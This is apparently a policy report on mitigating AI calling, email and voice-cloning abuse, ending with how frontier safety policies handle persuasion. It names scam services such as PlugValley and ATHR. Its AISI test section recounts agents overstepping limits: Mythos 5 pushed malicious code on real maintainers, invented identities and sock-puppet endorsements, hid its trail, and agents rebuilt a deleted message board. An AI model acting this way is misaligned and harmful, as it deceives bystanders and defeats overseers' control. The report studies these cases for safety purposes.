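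Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, is more useful for comparing limits on websites. In a trial announced in August 2025, Anthropic blocked whole categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Users decided which other sites Claude could use, and Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

OpenAI let ChatGPT agent open a bank's website while the user watched, but trained it to refuse transfers, which it did 89% of the time in tests. Anthropic's agent could not open the site at all, so it couldn't make a transfer even if someone talked it into trying, but it also couldn't check a balance. Neither company blocked email, the easiest way for either agent to reach a stranger.

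### Tool limits, trained rules and confirmations

A limit built into a tool applies regardless of the model's output. OpenAI uses one against a common method of stealing data, in which an attacker gets an agent to open a web address containing the stolen information. Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks it against an index of public web pages. An address containing someone's bank balance should not be in that index, so the agent must try another site or the user gets a warning. Tool limits are reliable but narrow, and an attacker who can't use a web address may try email instead.

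A trained rule can cover cases that nobody listed in advance. No list of blocked numbers or websites can identify an email in which the user pretends to be someone's lawyer, but a model may recognize it and refuse. However, the model sometimes misses such a request, and a determined user can keep rewording it.

A confirmation works only if the user pays attention to it. OpenAI acknowledged, when writing about its coding agent, that people approve commands without fully understanding them because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. Confirmations also protect the user much more than the recipient. A user who wants to defraud someone will approve the message, so asking for confirmation won't stop the fraud.

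For an honest user whose agent reads a malicious email, trained rules and confirmations work together:

**Messages sent = A × f × [(1 − c) + c × u]**

*A* is the number of malicious emails that agents read, *f* is the share whose instructions they follow, *c* is how often an agent asks before sending, and *u* is how often the user approves without noticing the problem. Suppose 1,000 emails each tell an agent to ask the user's relatives for money. If agents follow 5% of them, the rate at which ChatGPT agent failed to ignore instructions on web pages, they make 50 attempts. The values of *u* below are invented.

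| Share of bad requests that users approve | Sent if the agent asks 91% of the time | Sent if it asks 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 14 | 10 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 |

An agent that almost always asks for approval cuts scam messages by about four fifths for careful users, but by only about a quarter for users who approve one bad request in five. OpenAI's published tests measure how often the agent asks, but the reduction depends at least as much on how carefully people read the requests.

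The formula also assumes that following an injected instruction doesn't make an agent less likely to ask for approval. That is optimistic, since an attacker can write that the user has already approved the message. If agents always believed this, all 50 messages would go out, including those to the relatives of careful users.

If the same 1,000 emails told dots to text the relatives instead, and OpenAI's limit works as described, none of the texts would arrive.

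## Calling services sold to developers and to criminals

If a developer withholds phone calls from its own assistant, scammers can still buy calling services from other companies, some of which sell to businesses and programmers and some to criminals. How much denial achieves depends partly on how good these alternatives are.

### The CERT notice on Retell AI

Retell AI sells a service for building voice agents that make and answer phone calls. A customer writes instructions for the agent, chooses a voice and connects a phone number. According to Retell AI's *Changelog* (2026), customers have been able to do this from inside ChatGPT since March 2026 and to use OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live-1 since November. GPT-Live-1 can therefore talk to strangers on the phone through Retell, although OpenAI has not given dots a phone line.

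The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued a notice about Retell on November 24, 2025. Kriplani (2025), in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency (LLM08) in Some LLM*, wrote that Retell gave its agents too much freedom and too few guardrails, meaning filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Attackers needed "minimal resources and technical knowledge" to run large phishing campaigns with these agents.

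CERT listed two flaws: a customer's instructions could make an agent pose as a human and carry out social engineering, and Retell did not validate those instructions. Unlike with most software flaws, the attacker doesn't have to break in and can be a customer using the product as sold. The notice is evidence that scammers could use Retell, but it doesn't show that any did, since Kriplani gives no test results and describes no victims.

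Kriplani advised developers to limit what their agents can do and to have a person approve high-risk or high-volume tasks. She also advised the public not to give sensitive information to AI voice agents, but this helps only call recipients who realize they are talking to one.

CERT had notified Retell in August 2025 and four other companies, Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI, in September. None of the five had sent a statement by the time CERT published the notice, which did not establish whether the other four had the same flaws. As of September 2026, CERT had not revised the notice, which still included Kriplani's line that Retell had released no statement.

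### What Retell has changed since

Retell appears never to have answered CERT in public, but in February 2026 it added filters as a safeguard, which customers can switch on for each agent. Retell AI's announcement, *Agent Guardrails, Webhook Testing, Auto-Failover, Billing Transparency & more* (2026), does not mention CERT.

Retell AI's *Guardrails* lists nine kinds of speech that a customer can choose to block, including harassment, gambling and "illicit and harmful activity." None is specifically about impersonation or fraud, though the "illicit" category might cover some of it. When an agent is about to say something forbidden, the filter substitutes a harmless line and the call continues. This protects a clinic whose agent might start giving medical advice, but does little for people who receive scam calls, because a scammer has no reason to turn the filter on.

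Retell's identity check is more relevant to fraud. According to Retell AI's *KYC Verification*, customers must pass it before placing outbound calls. Retell approves some customers automatically from their registration details and asks the rest for government ID. It allows one verified account per person, which makes it harder for someone to return after a ban. Retell doesn't give a start date for the check, so it may be older than the CERT notice.

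Retell can also block calls itself. PropertyBots.AI, which automates calls for real estate businesses, complained in *Urgent* (2026), a post on Retell's forum, that Retell had blocked seven of its calls over six days for a possible breach of Retell's terms. The company said it called only people who had asked to hear from its client, and later confirmed that the problem was resolved. One case shows little about how many scammers Retell catches, but it does show that Retell sometimes enforces its terms and that a customer who may have done nothing wrong can lose several days of business as a result.

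Retell leaves other checks to the customer. In November 2026 it launched a dialer that works through a list of contacts. The dialer can compare each number with do-not-call registries and check the local time before calling, but Retell describes each check as "a toggle per campaign." HighLevel also sells AI calling to businesses. According to its *Voice AI Outbound Calling Compliance Checks*, an automated system reviews the customer's identity, the recipient's consent and the calling hours before any outbound AI call.

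Retell also sells features meant to get people to answer calls and stay on the line. Its dialer can show a number from the recipient's own area code, and an optional "Colloquial Model" rewrites stiff phrases that reveal the caller is a machine. These features could help a scammer as well as a dentist's office making reminder calls.

### DialMCP

DialMCP, a free pilot service from Datawizz, lets assistants such as Claude, Codex and ChatGPT call US and Canadian numbers. The "MCP" in its name stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. The user verifies their own phone number with a texted code, and that number appears on the recipient's phone.

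Unlike Google, Datawizz permits calls to private people, and even suggests asking the agent to call a friend as a test. It relies on mitigations to make these calls safe. In documentation from July 2026, DialMCP describes these mitigations as rules on its own servers, "not as model instructions the agent could talk itself out of."

| | Retell AI | DialMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | Automatic approval or government ID | A phone number confirmed by text |
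| Number of calls | Campaigns covering whole contact lists | 3 an hour, 10 a day, 2 a day to the same number |
| Do-not-call requests | Customer can switch registry checks on or off | One permanent list that applies to all users |
| Purpose of the call | Optional filters on what the agent says | A review of the stated purpose before dialing |

The review of a call's purpose is a weaker safeguard than the call limits and the do-not-call list because it depends on the user's description. A scammer can describe a call asking for bail money as a family emergency, and a reviewer who sees only that description cannot tell whether the emergency is real.

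DialMCP's agent opens every call by saying that it is an AI, whom it is calling for, and that it is recording. DialMCP checks afterwards that the agent said this. The check can reveal a fault in the system, but too late to help the person who took the call.

Ten calls a day is about 300 a month, so scammers would need nearly 670 confirmed numbers to place the 200,000 abusive calls in the earlier example. The limit reduces the total harm but doesn't protect the ten people a single scammer can still reach each day. If 2% of them lost $5,000 each, the scammer would take $1,000 a day on average. He would probably take less, since he would have to call from a number that investigators could trace and let the agent announce itself.

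A recipient can opt out of all DialMCP calls without opening an account, but the opt-out doesn't apply to other services, such as DialFetch, which also calls on behalf of assistants. DialFetch says its agents identify themselves as AI "by default" and will not collect passwords or full card numbers. These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't inspect DialMCP's calling system because its code is closed.

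### How cloning companies check consent

A calling service supplies the phone line, but a scammer posing as somebody's grandson also needs the grandson's voice. In March 2025 the US nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six companies that sell voice cloning. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, as a scammer would.

IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that four of the companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked the researchers to confirm, by ticking a box or in a similar way, that they had the right to clone the voice. The researchers could "easily create" a clone with those four companies' products from publicly accessible audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

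Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports judged it easy to bypass. Resemble AI's safeguards were also better than a tick-box, though not foolproof. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* counts five companies, rather than four, with safeguards that are easy to bypass. The fifth is probably Descript, whose technical check was weak.

Most of the companies would also have struggled to trace a scammer. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new users only for a name and an email address. ElevenLabs charged for cloning, which leaves a payment record, although criminals can pay with stolen cards.

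For *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, Proof News tested ElevenLabs' $5-a-month plan in 2024 and only had to tick a box to clone a voice. The company said that it used a "voice CAPTCHA" to verify speakers in its professional version, which cost $99 a month, but a scammer could have avoided that check by choosing the cheaper plan. OpenAI, by contrast, was then withholding Voice Engine from all but a few partners.

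Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent and for stronger enforcement of existing consumer protection law. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since, so the results may not describe what these companies sell now.

Some companies rely on contract terms. LiveKit's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a platform for building voice agents, forbids using cloned voices for scams and makes customers solely responsible for their own users' compliance. Terms like these give the company grounds to close an account, but they don't prevent scam calls before then.

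### ATHR and PlugValley

Criminals can also buy services made for fraud. Public information about two of them, ATHR and PlugValley, comes from security companies that sell protection against such attacks.

mesazona's *New ATHR vishing platform uses AI voice agents for automated attacks* (2026), a blog post from April, relays findings about ATHR from researchers at Abnormal, an email security company. ATHR covers a whole attack, from a fake email that imitates a known brand to a phone conversation that extracts the victim's login details. The post calls the attacks fully automated but also mentions human operators, so it isn't clear how much of the talking AI does. Abnormal has a commercial interest in the threat because its products are meant to stop such emails, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

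SOCRadar's *How AI Changed Vishing* (2026) describes PlugValley, a subscription service that specializes in getting people to read out the one-time codes that banks and other services use to confirm a login. It offers a synthetic voice, ready-made scripts, false caller ID and a marketplace for stolen account data. The customer watches the call on a screen and chooses what the bot should ask for next, without speaking.

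SOCRadar reproduces the logs of two sessions. In one, the person who answered gave up a code and the call ended after 56 seconds. In the other, the first attempt reached voicemail and the person hung up on the second. SOCRadar doesn't establish whether these people were victims or someone testing the service, and two sessions are too few to estimate the usual success rate. SOCRadar also doesn't report the service's price or the number of users or victims. The article ends by promoting SOCRadar's own AI security product.

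PlugValley's bot follows a fixed script and, as SOCRadar acknowledges, can't improvise when a conversation goes off course. In that respect it is worse than the agents honest businesses can build with Retell. It appeals to users because it requires almost no skill, and PlugValley recommends its simplest type of call to beginners.

### Whether scammers would go elsewhere

These services support the main objection to denial. If OpenAI doesn't let dots make phone calls, a scammer can still subscribe to PlugValley, open an account with a careless calling company, or pay people to make the calls. In that case, denial takes a useful feature away from honest users without protecting anyone from fraud.

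But a criminal service can substitute for a mainstream one only if it works about as well. A flexible agent could answer a suspicious customer's questions where PlugValley's script would fail. A mainstream service also offers reliable phone connections and technical support. Buyers of criminal services have to worry that sellers will cheat them. PlugValley's marketplace has an escrow system for disputes, which suggests that its customers sometimes cheat each other.

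Ease of use also matters because someone who has never run a scam may not go looking for a criminal marketplace, whereas a professional fraud ring will find another tool. PlugValley's beginner mode weakens this argument, but a beginner still has to find the service and trust it with his money.

The low cost of ViKing's calls suggested that price is a limited obstacle to scams, and it matters mainly to crude mass ones. Retell AI charges 3.5 cents a minute for its own language model and 1.5 cents for its cheaper voices, plus fees for the voice engine and phone line. If only one call in 10,000 brings in $5,000, the average call earns 50 cents, so a scammer can make money at ten cents a call but not at a dollar.

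A large developer's release can also increase the number of abusive calls. Removing DialMCP would affect few scammers, but a calling feature in ChatGPT would reach an enormous number of people at once, so even a very low rate of abuse would produce many such calls.

A developer is also responsible for what its own product does, whatever scammers would do without it. If an assistant talks a woman out of her savings, she has a grievance against the company that built it, even if a rival's product would have called her the next day. The objection that scammers would switch to a rival also becomes circular when every company uses it, since each of the five companies that CERT notified could point to the other four. This responsibility doesn't necessarily require a company to deny the capability, because strong mitigations might also meet it.

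### Counting the calls that would have happened anyway

The basic harm formula can include substitution:

**Added loss = N × a × (1 − m) × L × (s − r × s₀)**

*N* is again the number of calls, *a* the abusive share, *L* the loss per success and *s* the success rate. The new terms are *r*, the share of abusive calls that would have happened anyway, and *s₀*, the success rate those calls would have had by other means. Here *m* is the share of abusive calls that safeguards stop. The formula assumes that when safeguards stop a scammer who has an alternative, he goes back to it, so his call has no net effect on harm.

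This example uses the earlier invented figures of 200,000 abusive calls a month, a $5,000 loss, a success rate of 2% with the feature and 1.5% without it, and a benefit of $10 million a month.

| Abusive calls that would have happened anyway | Added victims a month | Added loss without mitigation | Abusive calls that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | $20 million | 50% |
| 25% | 3,250 | $16.25 million | 38% |
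| 50% | 2,500 | $12.5 million | 20% |
| 80% | 1,600 | $8 million | none |
| All | 1,000 | $5 million | none |

The feature passes without safeguards once about two thirds of the abusive calls would have happened anyway.

A developer could easily overestimate *r* by counting scammers instead of calls. Suppose everyone who abuses the feature was already a scammer, but each used to place 50 calls a day and now places 200. Counting scammers would put *r* at 100%, but only 25% of the calls would have happened anyway, and the added loss is $16.25 million.

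A call that would not otherwise have happened adds $100 of harm on average, whereas one that merely moves from another service adds $25 (the extra 0.5% of $5,000). Identity checks probably deter a first-time scammer more than an organized ring with stolen documents, so they may stop the more harmful calls first. In the 50% row, safeguards that work equally well on everyone must stop 20% of all abusive calls. If they affect only calls that would not otherwise have happened, they need to stop a quarter of those, or 12.5% of the total.

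Nobody has published a measurement of *r* for a calling product. ATHR and PlugValley show that it is above zero. Without figures on how many people use them, or what those people did before, we can't tell which row of the table describes a real product.

### Defenses at the receiving end

Protections on the recipient's phone work against PlugValley as well as against a misused mainstream product. They lower *s* and *s₀* together, so a scammer gains nothing by switching services.

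*Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes several scam protections that Google announced for Android in October 2026. For participating banks, Android checks through the bank's app whether the bank placed an incoming call. If it didn't, the phone hangs up and alerts the user. Nobody has to recognize a synthetic voice or a suspicious phrase, because the bank knows whom it is calling.

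The check covers only callers who claim to be from a participating bank. If Android identifies these callers by the number on the screen, it may miss a scammer who calls from an unknown number and says he is from the bank. The check can't help when a scammer poses as a grandson.

Other Android protections limit what a scammer gains from a successful call. Some scammers persuade people to forward their calls, which lets the scammer receive login codes sent by phone. Android will stop apps from turning on call forwarding in the background and warn users who enter a forwarding code themselves. Google planned to introduce these protections in early December on Pixel and some other phones. Android also hides login and payment fields while a user shares their screen, and Pogorelec reports that Google is extending this to web pages.

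Other companies are building systems that listen for manipulation during a call. Microsoft is adding one to its workplace app Teams to warn users about unfamiliar callers, according to *That Teams caller claiming to be IT could soon trigger an AI* (Endicott, 2026). The Montréal startup OnGuardAI alerts an older person's family while the scammer is still on the line. Its representative Richard Gotlieb said in *OnGuardAI launches app to flag scam calls in real time* (Nichols, 2026) that it keeps no recordings or transcripts.

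Such warnings may help, since a single warning made listeners in the Korean experiment more suspicious. But false alarms could undo the benefit. If most warnings interrupt calls from a real doctor or IT department, people will learn to ignore them.

Commercial callers are also adapting to call screening, which many phones can use to ask an unknown caller to explain the call before the owner picks up. In May 2026 Retell AI added a feature that lets its agents detect screening and deliver a prepared message "designed to get through." A pharmacy has a good reason to use this feature, but it also makes screening less useful against anyone who uses Retell dishonestly.

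Two defenses need no software. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) recommends placing the call yourself, so that the scammer doesn't control the line. *AI Voices Now Talk Like People. How to Beat the Scam Calls* (Stone, 2026) recommends a family safe word. A scammer can clone a grandson's voice without knowing the word, but the grandmother has to remember to ask for it while she believes he is in jail.

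In the 50% row of the table, the feature adds $12.5 million in losses. If 40% of recipients had protections that stopped half the scams aimed at them, the overall success rate would fall by a fifth and the added loss would drop to $10 million, the break-even point. The other 60%, including anyone who answers an old landline, would be no safer.

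## The British test in which agents invented false identities

In July 2026, an AI agent invented false identities and used them to pressure a software developer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The test measured how well several models could hack. Nobody had asked the agents to impersonate anyone or given them a tool for it. An agent can look for another route when its first approach fails, just as a scammer who cannot get an account with one calling service can try the next, and in this test that led to the deception of real people.

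### Seven models and an open internet connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for hacking tests. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and the incident took place between July 25 and 28.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full capabilities. Both were common practice in such tests. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

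AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they were safe. If they had misbehaved in 5% of their runs, AISI would still have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

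The 9 runs out of 43 also can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this by itself, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. That earlier agent had also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

### The maintainer who refused the code

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source software project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Mythos 5 searched the internet for a way to solve its challenge and found a real project, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the two developers it targeted had no connection to the test.

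The agent then researched the project's maintainers, created several identities and used them to press for approval. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of the episode from AISI's technical report. After someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that the agent timed this comment to read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated." The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and considered starting again with a new identity.

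A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, though it acknowledges that some had limited real-world effects and that several came close to causing harm. The worst attempts failed because people were careful, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped them.

Unlike someone answering a scam call, the maintainer also had time to read the proposed code and see another user's warning.

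AISI learned of the episode on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the diagram's timeline covers more than 34 hours. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents that summer.

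### Whether the agent thought its targets were real

AISI warned against drawing broad conclusions from a few events under unusual conditions. It could not say how likely such behavior would be elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. Some task prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But in other runs, agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

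If the agent believed that the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its lies would be less worrying. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested for this belief on behalf of AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the summary of past work that Mythos 5 had been relying on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

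With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. It often defended the attack with poor arguments. For example, it argued that a project's maintainer must be simulated because the project included instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the poor arguments favored continuing, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning," in which the model settles on whichever conclusion lets it finish the task.

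The researchers relied on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what drove its behavior. Still, the experiment makes an innocent misunderstanding less plausible. It also suggests a problem for monitoring. In a separate incident, the reasoning of Mythos 5 made its actions look legitimate, and Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged them.

AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In October, AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR, which does not appear to have published its findings.

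### How the companies and others responded

OpenAI told Scientific American that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use." AISI agrees and saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI had published its own account on August 4. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a model used real external accounts or services beyond the simulated network.

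Anthropic at first called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. In October it published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and described the use of fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty," according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Some outsiders put more of the responsibility on the people who set up the test. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more troubled by how often agents from different developers chose routes their operators had not authorized.

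These views are compatible. People decided to connect the agents to the internet, but the instruction to hack a simulated network did not include lying to a stranger. AISI had also switched off the filters against hacking, but that doesn't explain everything. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that the models still had their alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. That training should have discouraged deception.

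### Denying a tool and denying an ability

AISI approved internet access but never approved an impersonation tool. Internet access let an agent open accounts, post comments, send emails and share files, all of which honest users do every day. Together, these actions were enough for an agent to pose as several people who agreed with one another.

Denying an agent a tool therefore withholds an ability only if none of its remaining tools, alone or together, can provide that ability. OpenAI's dots, for example, cannot text strangers but can email them. An agent without a phone line but with open internet access and a way to pay might sign up for a commercial calling service. Whether it could then phone anyone would depend on that service's identity checks.

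Such checks can work. When AISI later simulated the exercise, Mythos 5 sometimes gave up because it could not get an email account or register with the site that hosted the code. But a developer that relies on other companies' registration forms has not itself denied the model any capability.

OpenAI had the same problem in its own systems. Its researchers reported in August that agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had been using an internal software store as a message board, where they shared passwords and divided up work. OpenAI deleted the board, revoked the credentials and rebuilt the system. The agents then re-created the board by another method, according to Scientific American.

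A reviewer who asks only what a tool is for will miss this kind of problem. AISI wanted the agents to download software, a modest purpose, but the connection it approved also let them write to anyone. A connection that could only download files from a short list of sites would have been much closer to that purpose. Those sites would still need to be chosen carefully, because a site that hosts software may also let visitors open accounts and post messages.

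AISI wanted to know what a real attacker, who has access to the whole internet, could do with these models. If it restricts the agents' access too much, it may underestimate the danger. This reason for broad access seldom applies to consumer products. An assistant that books dental appointments, for example, does not need to create accounts in other people's names.

A developer also has to check that a denial has taken effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had meant to deny internet access, and Claude was told in its prompts that it had none, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, 15 real systems downloaded and ran a software package that a model had published. The agents in AISI's test also reached real systems, but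 AISI had meant to allow them internet access.

Instructing agents not to attack real people does not replace closing the connection. AISI had not given its agents this instruction because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed it. In the follow-up experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications. The instruction was a useful mitigation, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

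Some organizations have since moved toward denial. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026). The cutoff removes every ability that depends on internet access, including many harmless ones.

### Approvals that expire as models improve

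Before the incident, AISI had considered the risk of open internet access and accepted it for earlier generations of models, but by its own account it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced."

A small change in an agent's behavior can make an old approval unsafe. If each run has a probability *p* of an incident and there are *n* independent runs, then:

**Chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

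AISI tested Mythos 5 over 43 runs. If the probability of an incident is 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one incident in 43 runs is 4%. At 1% per run the chance is 35%, and at 5% it is 89%. An evaluator might reasonably accept a 4% chance and refuse an 89% chance. The per-run probabilities are illustrative, and the formula does not fit runs in which agents help one another.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured how such behavior varies between models. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges and, with the cyber filters again off, recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

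| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 made no attempts in 500 runs, which could have led an evaluator to approve open internet access. The same approval would have been a serious mistake for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not going through with an attack help explain the change, because they were mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model can overcome these obstacles, so GPT-5.5's perfect score was a poor basis for trusting later models.

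The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. But it also had reasons for attacking that did not depend on whether the results were real. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the model treated attacks on outsiders as within the rules of its task.

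Newer models are not always worse, as Mythos 5.1 made an attempt in only 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. Better alignment may be the reason, but the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment, and may have behaved well because of that. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluations around October 1, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default for these tests, so they have an occasion to consider whether it is needed.

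A justification can also become outdated if it doesn't name the model it covers. If AISI had approved open internet access only for GPT-5.5, it would have had to make a new decision for GPT-5.6 Sol. Approval of a calling feature should also be limited to a named model, since a developer may test an agent's calls with one model and replace it a few months later without changing the phone tool. However, retesting every new model takes time, and the results are harder to trust when the model can tell that it is being tested.

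## Where these decisions sit in release policies and law

AISI changed its rules on internet access after an incident. Large AI companies try to set such rules in advance through frontier safety policies, which state the conditions for developing and releasing their most capable models. These policies can stop a release, but they are designed to prevent disasters. Under OpenAI's current policy, a product could be very good at phone fraud without crossing any of the policy's thresholds.

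### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy lists a few dangers and sets capability thresholds for each, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It also names the people who decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by meaningfully helping people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It is rated Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

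A decision under the framework goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it, and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first.
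3. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could come about, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, further testing, or different safeguards or release conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board can reverse it.

The group can only advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it.

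OpenAI sometimes assumes the worse case when the evidence is unclear. For example, it rated ChatGPT agent High for biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The rating meant extra safeguards, and OpenAI released the agent with them.

OpenAI's framework favors mitigation over denial. In its list of changes, OpenAI writes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability," and it wants the advisory group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible." But one of the safeguards it lists against a misaligned model is denial at the level of the tool, which means limiting the model's internet access, tools and credentials so that it cannot carry out a harmful action. The same method keeps dots from texting strangers.

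The framework applies to new frontier models and to significant new features that make an earlier assessment out of date. It ordinarily does not require new safety measures for fine-tuned versions of a model that was below High. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025).

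### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 under the first version of the framework, from December 2023. According to OpenAI, that version scored each danger as low, medium, high or critical, before and after mitigation. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its scores after mitigation were medium or below, and could continue developing it only if they were high or below.

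Operator's card gives these scores:

| Danger | Operator's score |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Low |
| Cybersecurity | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low |

Operator came closest to the limit on persuasion, where a score one level higher would have barred its release. OpenAI reused the persuasion score of GPT-4o, the model Operator was built on, instead of measuring it again. But Operator could send emails, which GPT-4o alone could not. Email lets its text reach people who never chose to talk to an AI, though it doesn't make the text more convincing.

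The second version, of April 15, 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for the most severe harms and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level." It said it would handle persuasion through other means, including its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported state legislation on labeling the origin of AI content.

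Most of these measures concern politics. Impersonating a bank or someone's grandson falls under OpenAI's general usage policies, which bar users from impersonating anyone without consent or a legal right. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called the argument for the change unpersuasive. He agreed that dealing with persuasion partly requires a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also cited the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A system that could produce such content would be extremely dangerous if it could talk to people by phone.

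A usage policy is weaker than a threshold because it binds the user instead of the company. OpenAI can close a scammer's account only after the scammer has used the product, and no test result requires OpenAI to keep the product off the market.

GPT-Live's launch in July 2026 illustrates the change. OpenAI's testers looked for scams and manipulation as well as voice cloning, but the Safety Advisory Group's formal finding covered only the three tracked dangers. OpenAI reported that neither GPT-Live model, working alone, could plausibly be High on any of them. If the testers had found that GPT-Live could talk most people into giving up a password, the framework would not have required OpenAI to hold it back, though OpenAI could still have chosen to.

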